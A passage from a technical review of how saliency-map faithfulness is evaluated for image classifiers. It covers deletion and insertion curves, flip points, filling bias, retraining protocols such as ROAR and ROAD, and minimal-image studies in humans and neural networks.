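The way patches are removed also affects the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps for a model that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They removed patches either by blacking them out or by attention masking, which excludes a patch from the model's internal computation. Grad-CAM's deletion area was similar with black (0.347) and attention masking (0.336), but the area for a random order of removal rose from 0.355 with black to 0.512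 with attention masking.

Grad-CAM's map was therefore hardly better than chance in the first case and much better in the second, although Grad-CAM's score barely changed. With black patches, the model's confidence probably collapsed regardless of which patches were replaced first. A curve for a random order, such as the one Samek and colleagues used, reveals this problem and requires only one more set of runs.

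Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the filling. The evidence for this is weak at the top of their table, where Grad-CAM and a method that combines gradients with attention swapped places between fillings, but their confidence intervals overlapped each time. The shrinking gap between good maps and random order is much clearer.

### Equal areas with different flip points

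Even with a fixed model and filling, the area doesn't show where the decision changes. These three invented deletion curves all have an area of 0.2:

| Target score | Flip point with two classes | Transition width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 until 20% of pixels are gone, then 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 until 5% of pixels are gone, then 0.158 | 5% | 0 |
| Straight line from 1 down to 0 at 40%, then 0 | 20% | 32% |

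For the second curve, the area is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.2. With two classes, the decision changes once 5% of the pixels are gone, but with 1,000 classes it may never change, because 0.158 can still be the highest probability if the other 999 classes share the rest fairly evenly. On the third curve, the decision changes at the same level as on the first, but the probability never changes abruptly.

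With two classes, the area puts a loose upper limit on the flip point. The target score is at least 0.5 until the first flip, so the area is at least half the flip point. An area of 0.2 means the first flip comes within the first 40% of removal. With 1,000 classes, this limit practically disappears because a class can lead with a probability only slightly above 0.001.

Anyone who has computed a deletion area can find the flip point to within one step without further runs, provided they recorded the highest-scoring class at each step. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) report both measures in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They set pixels to zero in the order given by each map and recorded the fraction removed when the predicted class changed. On ResNet50, the average was 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image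 to the real one. On ConvNeXt, a newer network, the averages were 43.8% and 53.2%.

RISE's average flip point on ResNet50 is more than twice the deletion area of 0.108 in the earlier table. If the probability stayed near 1 until the flip and then dropped to near 0, the two numbers would be about equal. The difference suggests that the probability often falls most of the way to 0 well before the predicted class changes, as in the ten-class example in the first section. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies used different images and took their networks from different software libraries.

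Møller and colleagues' measure also depends on the map. Removing pixels in a different order might change the same model's decision with far fewer pixels removed, so a flip after removing 24.2% of the pixels doesn't mean that the model needs 75.8% of the picture.

### Maps with the same ranking and different values

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, point out that both tests use only the ranking of the pixels. They rescaled the values of one map of a bird photograph to make three others. One version highlighted much of the picture and another only a small spot, but all four maps had identical deletion and insertion scores because the ranking never changed.

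This doesn't matter to someone who only wants an order in which to hide pixels, because the ranking is enough. But people who look at a heatmap respond to its colours. A small bright spot suggests to them that the model relied on very little of the image, and the deletion score can't confirm or refute that.

Gomez and colleagues propose two further kinds of measure. Sparsity describes how concentrated the map is, without using the model. It is the map's highest value divided by its mean, after rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1. Deletion correlation and insertion correlation measure how closely each region's map value tracks the change in the class score when that region is deleted or restored. For maps of ResNet50's decisions on bird photographs, the deletion correlations were between 0.31 and 0.57, and the insertion correlations were slightly below zero.

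These correlations could be low even if the map values are accurate. The change in probability at each step also depends on which pixels the experimenter has already removed and, because of softmax, on how close the model is to a tie. For example, the probability may change little when the experimenter removes the most important pixels if it is still on the flat part of the curve. Calculating the correlation from changes in the margin instead would avoid some of this distortion.

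### When deletion and insertion disagree

In the same bird experiment, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had the best deletion score of the methods applied to ResNet50, at 0.016, but its insertion score of 0.21 was worse than Score-CAM's 0.27. RISE, which had the best scores on ImageNet, was near the bottom on both tests.

In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) looked for such disagreements more systematically by comparing eight explanation methods on ImageNet photographs. For each method, the rank correlation between insertion and deletion scores was between −0.64 and −0.72. They conclude that the two tests apply opposite standards for a good explanation.

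These correlations are hard to interpret because Vandersmissen and Oramas describe them in two ways. In the methods section, they say they first reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant better, in which case negative correlations would mean that the scores conflict. But in the results section, they explain the negative correlations by saying that maps with higher insertion scores typically have lower deletion scores. That would mean the scores agree, since a low deletion score is good.

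Even if the conflict is real, differences between the images may cause it. If the model recognises one photograph very confidently even when much of it is missing, and barely recognises another, the first will tend to have a larger area under both curves, which is good for insertion and bad for deletion. Across many photographs, this produces a negative correlation between performance on the two tests, even if both would always rank the same map best for any one photograph. A better check would be whether the two tests rank several maps of the same photograph alike.

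Vandersmissen and Oramas also found stronger evidence that insertion and deletion scores disagree. Methods that produce smooth, blob-like maps, such as RISE and Grad-CAM, tended to do better on insertion, while methods that produce scattered dots tended to do better on deletion. When they blurred the maps from two of the dotted methods, the insertion scores improved considerably and the deletion scores became slightly worse, although the model and the photographs were the same.

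This makes sense given the images the model receives in each test. Early in an insertion test, only the top-ranked pixels are sharp, and scattered dots don't form a recognisable shape. Early in a deletion test, only those pixels are missing, but scattered holes can damage every part of the object at once. If both tests used the same filling, the deletion curve for a map would be the insertion curve for the reversed map, read from right to left. A good score on one test therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

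Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such measures test different claims. AOPC tests whether the model depends on the highlighted features, while insertion tests whether those features can support the prediction. An attribution map doesn't indicate which claim is meant, so the user has to decide which one matters. Shanklin et al. also prove that three related measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The proof doesn't cover the deletion and insertion areas, but the blurring experiment shows a similar conflict in practice.

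Møller and colleagues combine the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. This makes maps easy to rank, but it hides disagreement between the tests. A smooth map with an insertion area of 0.7 and a deletion area of 0.3 scores 0.4, and so does a dotted map with areas of 0.5 and 0.1.

### Correcting for different starting points

Starting confidence can distort averages over images. Suppose two deletion curves have the same shape, but one starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.45. If the first has an area of 0.18, the second has an area of 0.09, so its map appears twice as good.

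A simple correction is to divide each curve by its highest value, as Gomez and colleagues do. Every curve then starts at 1, provided that removing pixels never raises the score. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a gradient-based attribution method, rescales the scores by the gap in confidence between the two ends of the curve, the original picture and a blurred one, then clips them to between 0 and 1. Clipping hides any rise above the original confidence, and when the gap is small, the rescaling magnifies minor fluctuations.

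Matching the ends of the curves still doesn't make models comparable, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show with two very simple models. Each adds up four inputs with different weights:

- The first model has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4.
- The second model has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

Both models output 1 when all four inputs are 1, and 0 when all four are 0. The weights are the correct attributions. Removing the inputs from most to least important lowers the first model's output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the cumulative drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.9. Both explanations are correct, but the second gets a better score because its model relies mainly on one input.

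Edin and colleagues therefore compare each score with the best and worst that any order of removal could achieve for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

The possible range is 0.5 to 0.75 for the first model and 0.35 to 0.9 for the second, so both perfect explanations score 1 once the scores are rescaled to these ranges. Real models also differ widely. On the same data, the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared AOPC across models without allowing for such differences.

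The correction takes a lot of computation. Finding the exact limits means trying every order, which is feasible only for very short texts. Edin and colleagues offer an approximate search that builds up the order one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. Keeping five candidates would take about 12,000 runs to estimate both limits for a photograph divided into a 7×7 grid, and billions for 50,176 separate pixels. In most image studies, it is more practical to avoid comparing areas across models and to include a random order as a baseline.

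### Maps made to score well

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched for maps that maximise the insertion area, to find out what kind of map scores well on the test. Their search adjusted a series of nested masks to maximise the target class's score at each level of restoration. The resulting maps had the highest insertion areas on every network they tested, but they looked fragmented and noisy. The search could even produce the target prediction from an entirely black input.

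Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the network used the same internal features for the optimised pixels as for the original picture. They switched off channels in a late layer, one by one, until the probability for the intact picture fell below half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off, and the optimised maps kept about 79–82% of their insertion area on the convolutional networks. The selected pixels were therefore mostly producing the right answer through features that had mattered less for the original picture.

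A large insertion area shows that the chosen pixels can drive the output, but the model may have used something else when given the whole image. To address this, Zhang and McMillan block any search step that would move the network's internal activity further from its activity on the original image. This makes the maps more coherent but reduces their insertion area somewhat.

Møller and colleagues also optimise the areas, but they train a second network to predict a good map in a single pass. Averaged over four image classifiers, its maps reached an insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. With its maps, ResNet50's decision changed after 16.8% of the pixels were removed, compared with 24.2% for RISE. Because the training rewarded maps for doing well on these curves, the better score is not independent evidence that the maps are closer to the model's reasoning.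 The earlier change is still useful to someone who wants to change the decision by hiding few pixels.

### Retraining and other current practice

All these tests give the model damaged pictures unlike those it learned from. One response is to retrain the model on damaged pictures. The best-known protocol for this is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in which experimenters remove the top-ranked pixels from every picture in the dataset and train the model again. If accuracy stays high, the map supposedly missed the important pixels. By this standard, many popular attribution methods did no better than ranking pixels at random.

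Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute much of that result to pixels with negative map values. These pixels favour another class, so they are removed last, but they can still help a retrained model recognise the object. They suggest keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. If the map is good, the retrained model should then remain accurate. To save time, they retrain only the last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

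Retraining can help compare maps, but it can't be used to find the original model's flip point, because the retrained network is a different model and may change its decision at a different level of removal.

Most recent papers still test the original model. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports deletion and insertion results for its new heatmap method but describes such tests as imperfect. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), which covers classes that differ only in small details, runs both tests on 500 images and adds a score that rewards compact maps. Poolpol and colleagues report the area over the first 30% of removal as well as the full area, because the highest-ranked regions matter most to a reader of the map.

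*Saliency-R1* (2026) tests saliency maps for a model that writes text about pictures. It reports the normalised log-likelihood of the model's own answer after removing or restoring 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels, rather than the area under the curve. On one set of captioned photographs, its deletion scores were 5.46%, 4.77% and 2.57% lower than those of the next-best method at the three levels. Its lead was therefore largest at 5%, which a single area would not have shown.

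## How the filling for removed pixels changes the curve

Most image classifiers need a value at every pixel, so an experimenter who hides part of a photograph has to put something else there. The network then responds to the new content as well as to the missing content. A filling can preserve some of the evidence it was meant to hide, which delays the flip, or add evidence for another class, which brings the flip forward. In one experiment described below, accuracy fell to 50% after about 9% of the pixels were removed with one filling and after about 76% with another, with everything else unchanged.

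### One photograph under six fillings

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided a photograph of a flatworm into patches of 16×16 pixels and blacked out some of them. ResNet-50 then labelled the picture "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. "Crossword puzzle" is an understandable mistake, since the picture was covered in black squares. When they dropped the same patches from the input to a vision transformer, a type of network that can work without them, it answered either "flatworm" or the related "sea slug".

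Suppose an experimenter removes patches from this photograph in one fixed order and repeats the test with six fillings. Each has its own way of distorting the result:

| Filling | What it can leave behind | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Black | The outline of the worm, if the mask follows it | Hard edges and dark squares |
| Mean colour | The same outline | Edges, usually with less contrast |
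| Blur | Colours and coarse shapes | Soft, smooth areas |
| Noise | The same outline | A fine-grained texture |
| Inpainting (generated content) | Whatever the generator can infer from the surroundings | New textures or objects |
| Dropped patches | The positions of the gaps | No pixels, but an incomplete input |

The linear margin from the first section shows how these distortions move the flip point. With clean removal, the margin was 6 − 12*a* and the flip came at 0.5. Now suppose that a filling leaves behind a share *r* of the evidence in every removed pixel, and that it adds false evidence for the rival class, which lowers the margin by *e* once the filling covers the whole picture. Then

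m(a) = 6 − 12(1 − r)a − ea

and the flip comes at *a* = 6 / (12(1 − r) + e).

If blur leaves 40% of the evidence and adds nothing, the flip moves from 0.5 to 0.83. If black squares leave no evidence but add false evidence of *e* = 8, it moves to 0.3. With *r* = 0.4 and *e* = 4.8, the two errors cancel and the flip comes at exactly 0.5, as it would with clean removal. A plausible flip point therefore does not prove that the filling was neutral. The false evidence can also favour the target, making *e* negative. For example, an inpainting program might complete a half-hidden worm.

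### The same order of removal with three fillings

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements for three fillings: the mean colour, an interpolation from neighbouring pixels with a little added noise, and content from a generative network. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet-18 that classified 84.5% of the intact test images correctly. An attribution map based on integrated gradients set the order of removal, with the most important pixels first.

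| Pixels removed | Accuracy, mean colour | Accuracy, noisy interpolation | Accuracy, generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 68% | 75% |
| 30% | 22% | 54% | 69% |
| 50% | 15% | 46% | 67% |
| 70% | 12% | 37% | 61% |
| 90% | 11% | 25% | 25% |

Linear interpolation through these measurements, together with those Rong and colleagues made at 20% and 40% removal, gives 50% accuracy at about 9%, 39% and 76% removal. These figures describe average accuracy, not the points at which the model's decision changes for individual images.

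None of the three curves is the correct one. Filling with the mean colour probably adds false evidence, since accuracy nearly halves when only a tenth of the pixels are removed. Filling with generated content probably restores much of the removed information. Directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so a program can often guess a missing pixel from those around it.

The fraction of pixels removed is a poor measure of the information removed. In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) give an example of an evenly spaced mask that hides 80% of a picture's pixels with little effect on predictive performance. They also argue that dimming a region hides it from people but removes little information for a classifier, which can still detect the small differences between dark pixels.

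Generated content can also mislead the model. Rong and colleagues repeated the test with the least important pixels removed first. At 70% removal, accuracy was 71% with generated content and 54% with the mean colour. At 90%, it was 33% with generated content and 47% with the mean colour. The generator had too little of the picture left to work from, and they observed artefacts in its output. The same filling can therefore make a curve too high at one point and too low at another.

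### The out-of-distribution objection

A picture full of grey or black squares is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's training data, so training does little to constrain the model's response to it. The target score may fall because the squares hide a feature the model needs or because the squares themselves disrupt the model, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

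Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) show how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels contained enough information to classify most of the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

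A network can fail even when the whole scene is visible. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) shrank photographs to 128×128 pixels and placed them in a corner of a black 224×224 canvas. ResNet50 classified only 5.4% correctly, compared with 62.9% for DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. Shrinking the objects probably made the task harder for both networks, but it can hardly explain such a large gap. The black area, which covered two thirds of the canvas, must have affected ResNet50 far more than DeiT-S.

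Jain and colleagues call this problem missingness bias. They studied it in 10,000 ImageNet photographs by blacking out more and more 16×16 patches. When they removed half of each picture at random, ResNet-50 mostly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least prominent patches first, though the speed varied with the order of removal.

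They then removed patches in the order given by LIME, which fits a linear model to altered images. ResNet-50's decisions changed about as quickly when patches were removed in random order. Poolpol and colleagues had the same problem with black patches in breast scans.

Filling the removed pixels with the mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave similar results and didn't solve the problem. Blur reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise the contents of fully blurred pictures, so some of the improvement may come from incomplete removal.

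More realistic fillings may not resolve the objection, because a picture can look plausible to people and still differ from the training data, as Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*. They also question whether inpainting counts as removal, because it replaces a feature with something else. If a generator paints grass where a dog's head was, the curve measures the effect of swapping a head for grass, and a generator that painted carpet instead might give a different flip point.

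Even if the objection is right, the model's answer does flip when the picture is damaged. That can be useful to know if the model will be used on similarly damaged pictures, such as those from a camera with a blocked lens. But the flip doesn't show that the model relied on the hidden feature unless hiding something else of the same size has a clearly smaller effect.

### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

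With a vision transformer, part of an image can be removed without any filling. The model cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. The later layers exchange information between tokens and can process any number of them, so the experimenter can delete the tokens for the removed region and run the rest of the network on those that remain.

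In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a small transformer, ViT-S, usually kept its original prediction even when they removed large parts of the picture. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. They also removed the people from 21,634 photographs of people with other objects. The transformer's labels for the other objects changed less than those of a ResNet-50 that received black pixels instead.

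An incomplete set of tokens is still unfamiliar to a transformer trained only on whole images. To find out how much this matters, Jain and colleagues trained new copies of both networks with half of the patches removed at random. The new ResNet changed its predictions much less readily than the original, while the new transformer behaved almost exactly like the original. This is good evidence that missing tokens did little to disrupt this transformer, but the result may not hold for others. The remaining tokens also still encode their positions, so the network could respond to the shape of the gap.

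Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead, the transformer still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with dropped tokens. Both networks had trained with the same simple image variations, so those can't explain the gap.

Naseer and colleagues found an even larger gap with black patches. Despite its name, their PatchDrop method sets pixels to zero and keeps every token. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 70% with half of the patches blacked out at random, while ResNet50 had 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, reached 37% with 90% of the patches black. However, the DeiT models had trained with extensive image variations, which may account for some of their robustness.

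The shape of the mask matters for transformers too. With a coarse 4×4 grid, the gap between transformers and ResNet50 narrowed considerably, probably because large squares are more likely to hide everything that identifies the object. The largest transformer, ViT-L, became much less accurate when Naseer and colleagues shifted the mask so that its squares no longer lined up with the network's patches. A growing disk has the same alignment problem because its edge cuts through patches.

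Jain and colleagues drop a token if the mask touches any part of its patch, which removes slightly more than intended. A token-dropping curve also can't locate the flip more precisely than one patch, or about 0.5% of the picture. The attention masking that Poolpol and colleagues used has much the same effect as dropping tokens.

### Retraining studies a different model

ROAR, the remove-and-retrain protocol from the previous section, addresses the objection by training the network on images altered in the same way as the test images. Hooker and colleagues replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour in every training and test image. They then trained five new ResNet-50s from scratch for each combination of dataset, attribution method and removal level. With 18 methods and three datasets, this required 540 modified training and test sets.

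The popular methods that failed to beat a random order included gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. These three gradient-based methods also did no better than a simple edge detector that does not use the model. Two variants that combine squared or varying maps from noisy copies of the image did far better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps, and their artificial example shows that original and retrained models can differ in accuracy. They created data with 16 features. All 16 shared a source of noise, but only four contained information about the label. They fitted a linear model, then removed features, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy soon fell, while newly fitted models remained accurate until all twelve were gone.

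The original model probably depended on those twelve features, in which case the early fall in its curve was correct. A linear model can use uninformative features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the informative ones. The paper instead treats the early fall as a failure of the test without retraining, because it makes a worthless ranking look good.

### The class information in a mask

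Rong and colleagues found that retraining can also mislead because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the experimenter paints over the object. A new network can then solve the task by checking which side has the paint. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good map looks bad.

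They describe the problem with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the filled picture, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the class information in the filled picture. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the class information the picture adds when the mask is already known, and I(C; M) is the class information in the mask alone. The last term, I(C; M | x′), is what the mask would add when the filled picture is already known. With a plain filling, a network can read the mask directly from the picture, so this last term is close to zero and cancels almost none of the mask's own information.

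The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, with no pixel values, and for one attribution method its accuracy was almost 80%, compared with about 85% on full images. A small second network could also tell mean-colour pixels from original ones with almost no errors.

ROAD ("remove and debias") makes the mask harder to detect. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise to make the averages harder to recognise.

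This made the evaluation of attribution maps much more consistent. The table shows rank correlations between different ways of ranking eight attribution methods, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation:

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
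| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer necessary. Without it, evaluating one method takes 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. However, the gain in consistency did not extend to larger photographs of food, where agreement between the two orders of removal fell slightly with interpolation and no retraining.

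The high correlations also concern only the ranking of the methods. For the removal order in the earlier table, accuracy with interpolation at 50% removal was 46% for the original network and 68% for a retrained one. At 90% removal, the figures were 25% and 60%. Interpolation can therefore rank maps reliably even when the two networks have very different curves, so ROAD's success doesn't establish where the flip point is.

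A network that has never trained on masked pictures hasn't learned which masks go with which classes, so the leak is mainly a problem for retrained networks. An outline can still mislead the original network if it resembles a class.

ROAR and ROAD are both still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, a 2026 paper on a new attribution method, reports results on both, and also compares its maps with the known positions of objects, a test that removes no pixels. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent "blurriness bias" in both protocols, so a good score may partly reflect how blurry a map is.

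### Fine-tuning and other recent repairs

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) replaces full retraining with brief fine-tuning on randomly masked pictures. These masks don't depend on any attribution map, so they can't reveal the class the way ROAR's masks do, and one fine-tuned network can be used to test every map. The test removes a random part of the top-ranked region, but never removes more of the picture than the fine-tuning masks did.

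To check the method, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to attribution maps. Noisier maps should rank lower, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. The next table gives the rank correlations with this ranking for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ideal value is −1, and a positive value means the test tended to rank noisier maps higher. R-Fidelity is an earlier method that also removes only a random part of the region but doesn't change the network.

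| Test | Squared SmoothGrad maps | Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| R-Fidelity | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

Ordinary removal and ROAR both ranked the Grad-CAM maps in nearly reverse order. Adding noise scatters the removed pixels, which may do more damage than removing the compact region that Grad-CAM marks. Only F-Fidelity ranked both kinds of map in the right direction. R-Fidelity did equally well on the SmoothGrad maps, so part of the improvement seems to come from removing less, without changing the network.

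F-Fidelity is less suitable for finding a flip point because fine-tuning changes the network and the limit on removal can end the curve too early. If the fine-tuning masks hide at most 10% of the picture, the test can't find a flip that occurs at 24%. According to a catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, a German AI research centre, training with random masks may also make the results less faithful to the original model. Experimenters can check by drawing curves for both the original and fine-tuned networks. If the flip points agree, as Jain and colleagues' results suggest they often would for ViT-S, the fine-tuned network is a reasonable substitute.

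*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, published in 2026, proposes a less demanding fix called MCal, which corrects the model's outputs for masked images. It works with any type of model and needs no access to the model's internals. If the correction can change which class ranks first, the flip point depends on both the model and the correction, so an occlusion curve made with MCal should also show the uncorrected outputs.

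Qiu and colleagues instead estimate how normal each damaged picture is. Their inlier score compares the model's internal features for the picture with those typical of each class. The score is 1 for the intact picture and 0 for a completely grey one. When they build attribution maps, they multiply the class probability by this score so that abnormal pictures count for less.

Multiplying the class scores by the inlier score would lower the target score on an occlusion curve even if the model's confidence stayed the same. It wouldn't move the flip point, because it scales all the classes equally, but it would change the occlusion level at which the target score crosses 0.5. Plotting the inlier score as a separate line is more useful. A flip while the inlier score is still high is better evidence that a feature mattered than a flip after that score has fallen sharply.

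Large masks and unnatural fillings distort the curve least at its start. For this reason, *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, a 2025 study of models that describe pictures in words, measures the effect of removal only at 10%, 20% and 30%. However, a decision may not change until much more of the image has been removed.

### Controls for an occlusion curve

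The most useful controls don't change the model and only require repeating the curve with fillings that have different weaknesses. Black and the mean colour are a poor pair, because Jain and colleagues found that they distort ResNet-50's predictions in similar ways. A better set would be one plain colour, noisy interpolation and one inpainting method, plus dropped patches if the model is a transformer.

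For each filling, experimenters should also hide equally large areas at random positions. *READ* (2026), which presents an attribution method for video, compares its rankings with a random order and with one that favours the centre of the frame. The centre order is useful because people tend to centre their subjects when they film or take photographs, so even a ranking that ignores the model can locate the object.

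The random masks should match the tested mask in shape as well as area. A solid block of 7×7 patches covers a quarter of a 224×224 image and has 448 pixels of edge. The same 49 patches scattered with none touching have 3,136 pixels of edge, seven times as much. If edges disrupt the model, scattered patches will disrupt it more even if they hide nothing important. For a growing patch on a dog's head, the control should be the same growing patch placed elsewhere.

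The results might look like this invented example, in which the flip points are percentages of the picture hidden:

| Filling | Flip point, patch on the head | Median flip point, random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 12% | 14% |
| Noisy interpolation | 15% | 35% |
| Inpainting | 19% | 41% |

The black curve alone provides almost no evidence that the head matters, because a black patch elsewhere changes the decision at nearly the same size. With the other two fillings, a patch elsewhere has to be much larger than one on the head to change the decision. The head therefore probably matters, and the experimenter can report a flip point of 12–19% across the three fillings, along with the control values. The spread of the random flip points belongs in the report too, because a median of 35% means little if a quarter of the random patches changed the decision before 15%.

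## The smallest region that keeps or changes a decision

Cropping removes part of a picture without putting anything in its place, because the experimenter can enlarge the remaining piece to fill the frame. As the crop shrinks, the object eventually becomes unrecognisable, and this can happen very suddenly for both people and neural networks.

### Minimal images in people

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can still recognise. They started with ten greyscale images, each showing a different kind of object. The Weizmann Institute's *Minimal Recognizable Configurations (MIRCs) Project* page describes the procedure:

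1. Show a patch of the image to a group of people online and record how many recognise the object.
2. If at least half do, make five slightly reduced versions by cropping the patch or lowering its resolution.
3. Show each reduced version to new people.
4. Continue until a patch reaches 50% but none of its five reduced versions does. That patch is a minimal image.

About 14,000 people viewed a total of 3,553 different patches. Each person saw only one patch from each image, presumably because someone who has recognised an object in a large patch will also find it in a smaller one.

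The recognition rate fell by an average of 0.57 between a minimal image and the hardest of its five reduced versions. The procedure guarantees some drop, since the minimal image has to reach 50% and its reduced versions have to fall below that, and choosing the hardest version makes the drop look larger. But if everyone saw all ten images, each patch had about 40 viewers. The standard error of a 50% rate is then about 0.08, so chance can explain only a small part of the drop.

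The recognition rate is an average over people, like the mean disk curve for gravitational lenses. But a steep drop in the average is more informative than a gradual one, because it can only occur if many people stop recognising the object at the same step. According to the Weizmann Institute page, this suggests that different people use similar visual representations.

Ullman and colleagues also tested several computer models of the time, including a deep network, on the patches. The models' recognition rates fell much less at the same steps, and the researchers concluded that human vision uses features and processes that these models lack.

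### Sharp drops in neural networks

This comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because human answers had determined which patches to test. A network might have equally sharp drops elsewhere in the picture. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) searched for such drops in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*. Networks don't remember earlier crops, so they could test every square region of a given size on the same network. They rescaled each square to the network's input size and recorded whether the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Then they moved the square by one pixel, or shrank it by two, and checked whether the result changed.

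They did this for 500 ImageNet photographs and three networks. ResNet was the most sensitive. Shrinking the square by two pixels in at least one of the possible ways changed ResNet's result for nearly 2% of squares with sides 80% as long as the picture's shorter side, and for nearly 8% of squares with sides 20% as long. The paper calls this an eightfold increase, but its fractions give a fourfold one. For about 0.4% of the smaller squares, every possible way of shrinking them changed the result.

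About half of the changes went from wrong to right, so as a crop gradually shrinks, the correct answer can reappear as well as disappear. A bisection search can miss some of these changes.

The drops don't seem to come from rescaling, since Srivastava and colleagues got the same results with 224-pixel squares that needed no rescaling. They also tested whether the object's new position in the frame caused the drops. On CIFAR-10, they used a network that takes the strongest response over the whole image, which makes it less sensitive to position. Moving a small picture by one pixel on a black background changed this network's label in 10% of cases, compared with 75% for a network that took the strongest response over small areas. But moving the edges of a 12-pixel crop by one pixel still changed the label for about 65% of crops. So the pixels that enter or leave at the edge seem to matter more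 than the object's position.

These changes affected people much less than the networks. When separate groups of 20 people saw the two versions of 40 such crops, their success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56 points. This comparison has the opposite bias to the earlier one, because the networks' failures determined which crops people saw.

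Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, made the conditions more equal by running a search like Ullman's with a network in place of the human participants. They used BagNet-33, which bases its decisions on patches of 33×33 pixels. At each step they kept the reduced version with the highest score, and they stopped when all reduced versions scored below 0.5. On Ullman's images, the network's score fell by an average of 0.99 at the last step. Funke and colleagues put the corresponding drop for people at 0.71, and at 0.14 for the earlier models on patches chosen by people. (The 0.71 is higher than the 0.57 above because the two figures come from different calculations.)

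Both people and networks therefore show sharp drops, but usually in different places. The sizes of the drops are harder to compare, because the human figure is a share of many people and the network figure is one network's probability. Softmax can also exaggerate a drop in probability. For a picture of glasses, BagNet-33's probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step, a fall of almost 18 in log-odds. In the first section's example, the first model's margin fell by only 12 as the whole picture disappeared. Softmax is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the drop, though the network's margin at each earlier step would be better evidence.

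### Sufficient and necessary regions

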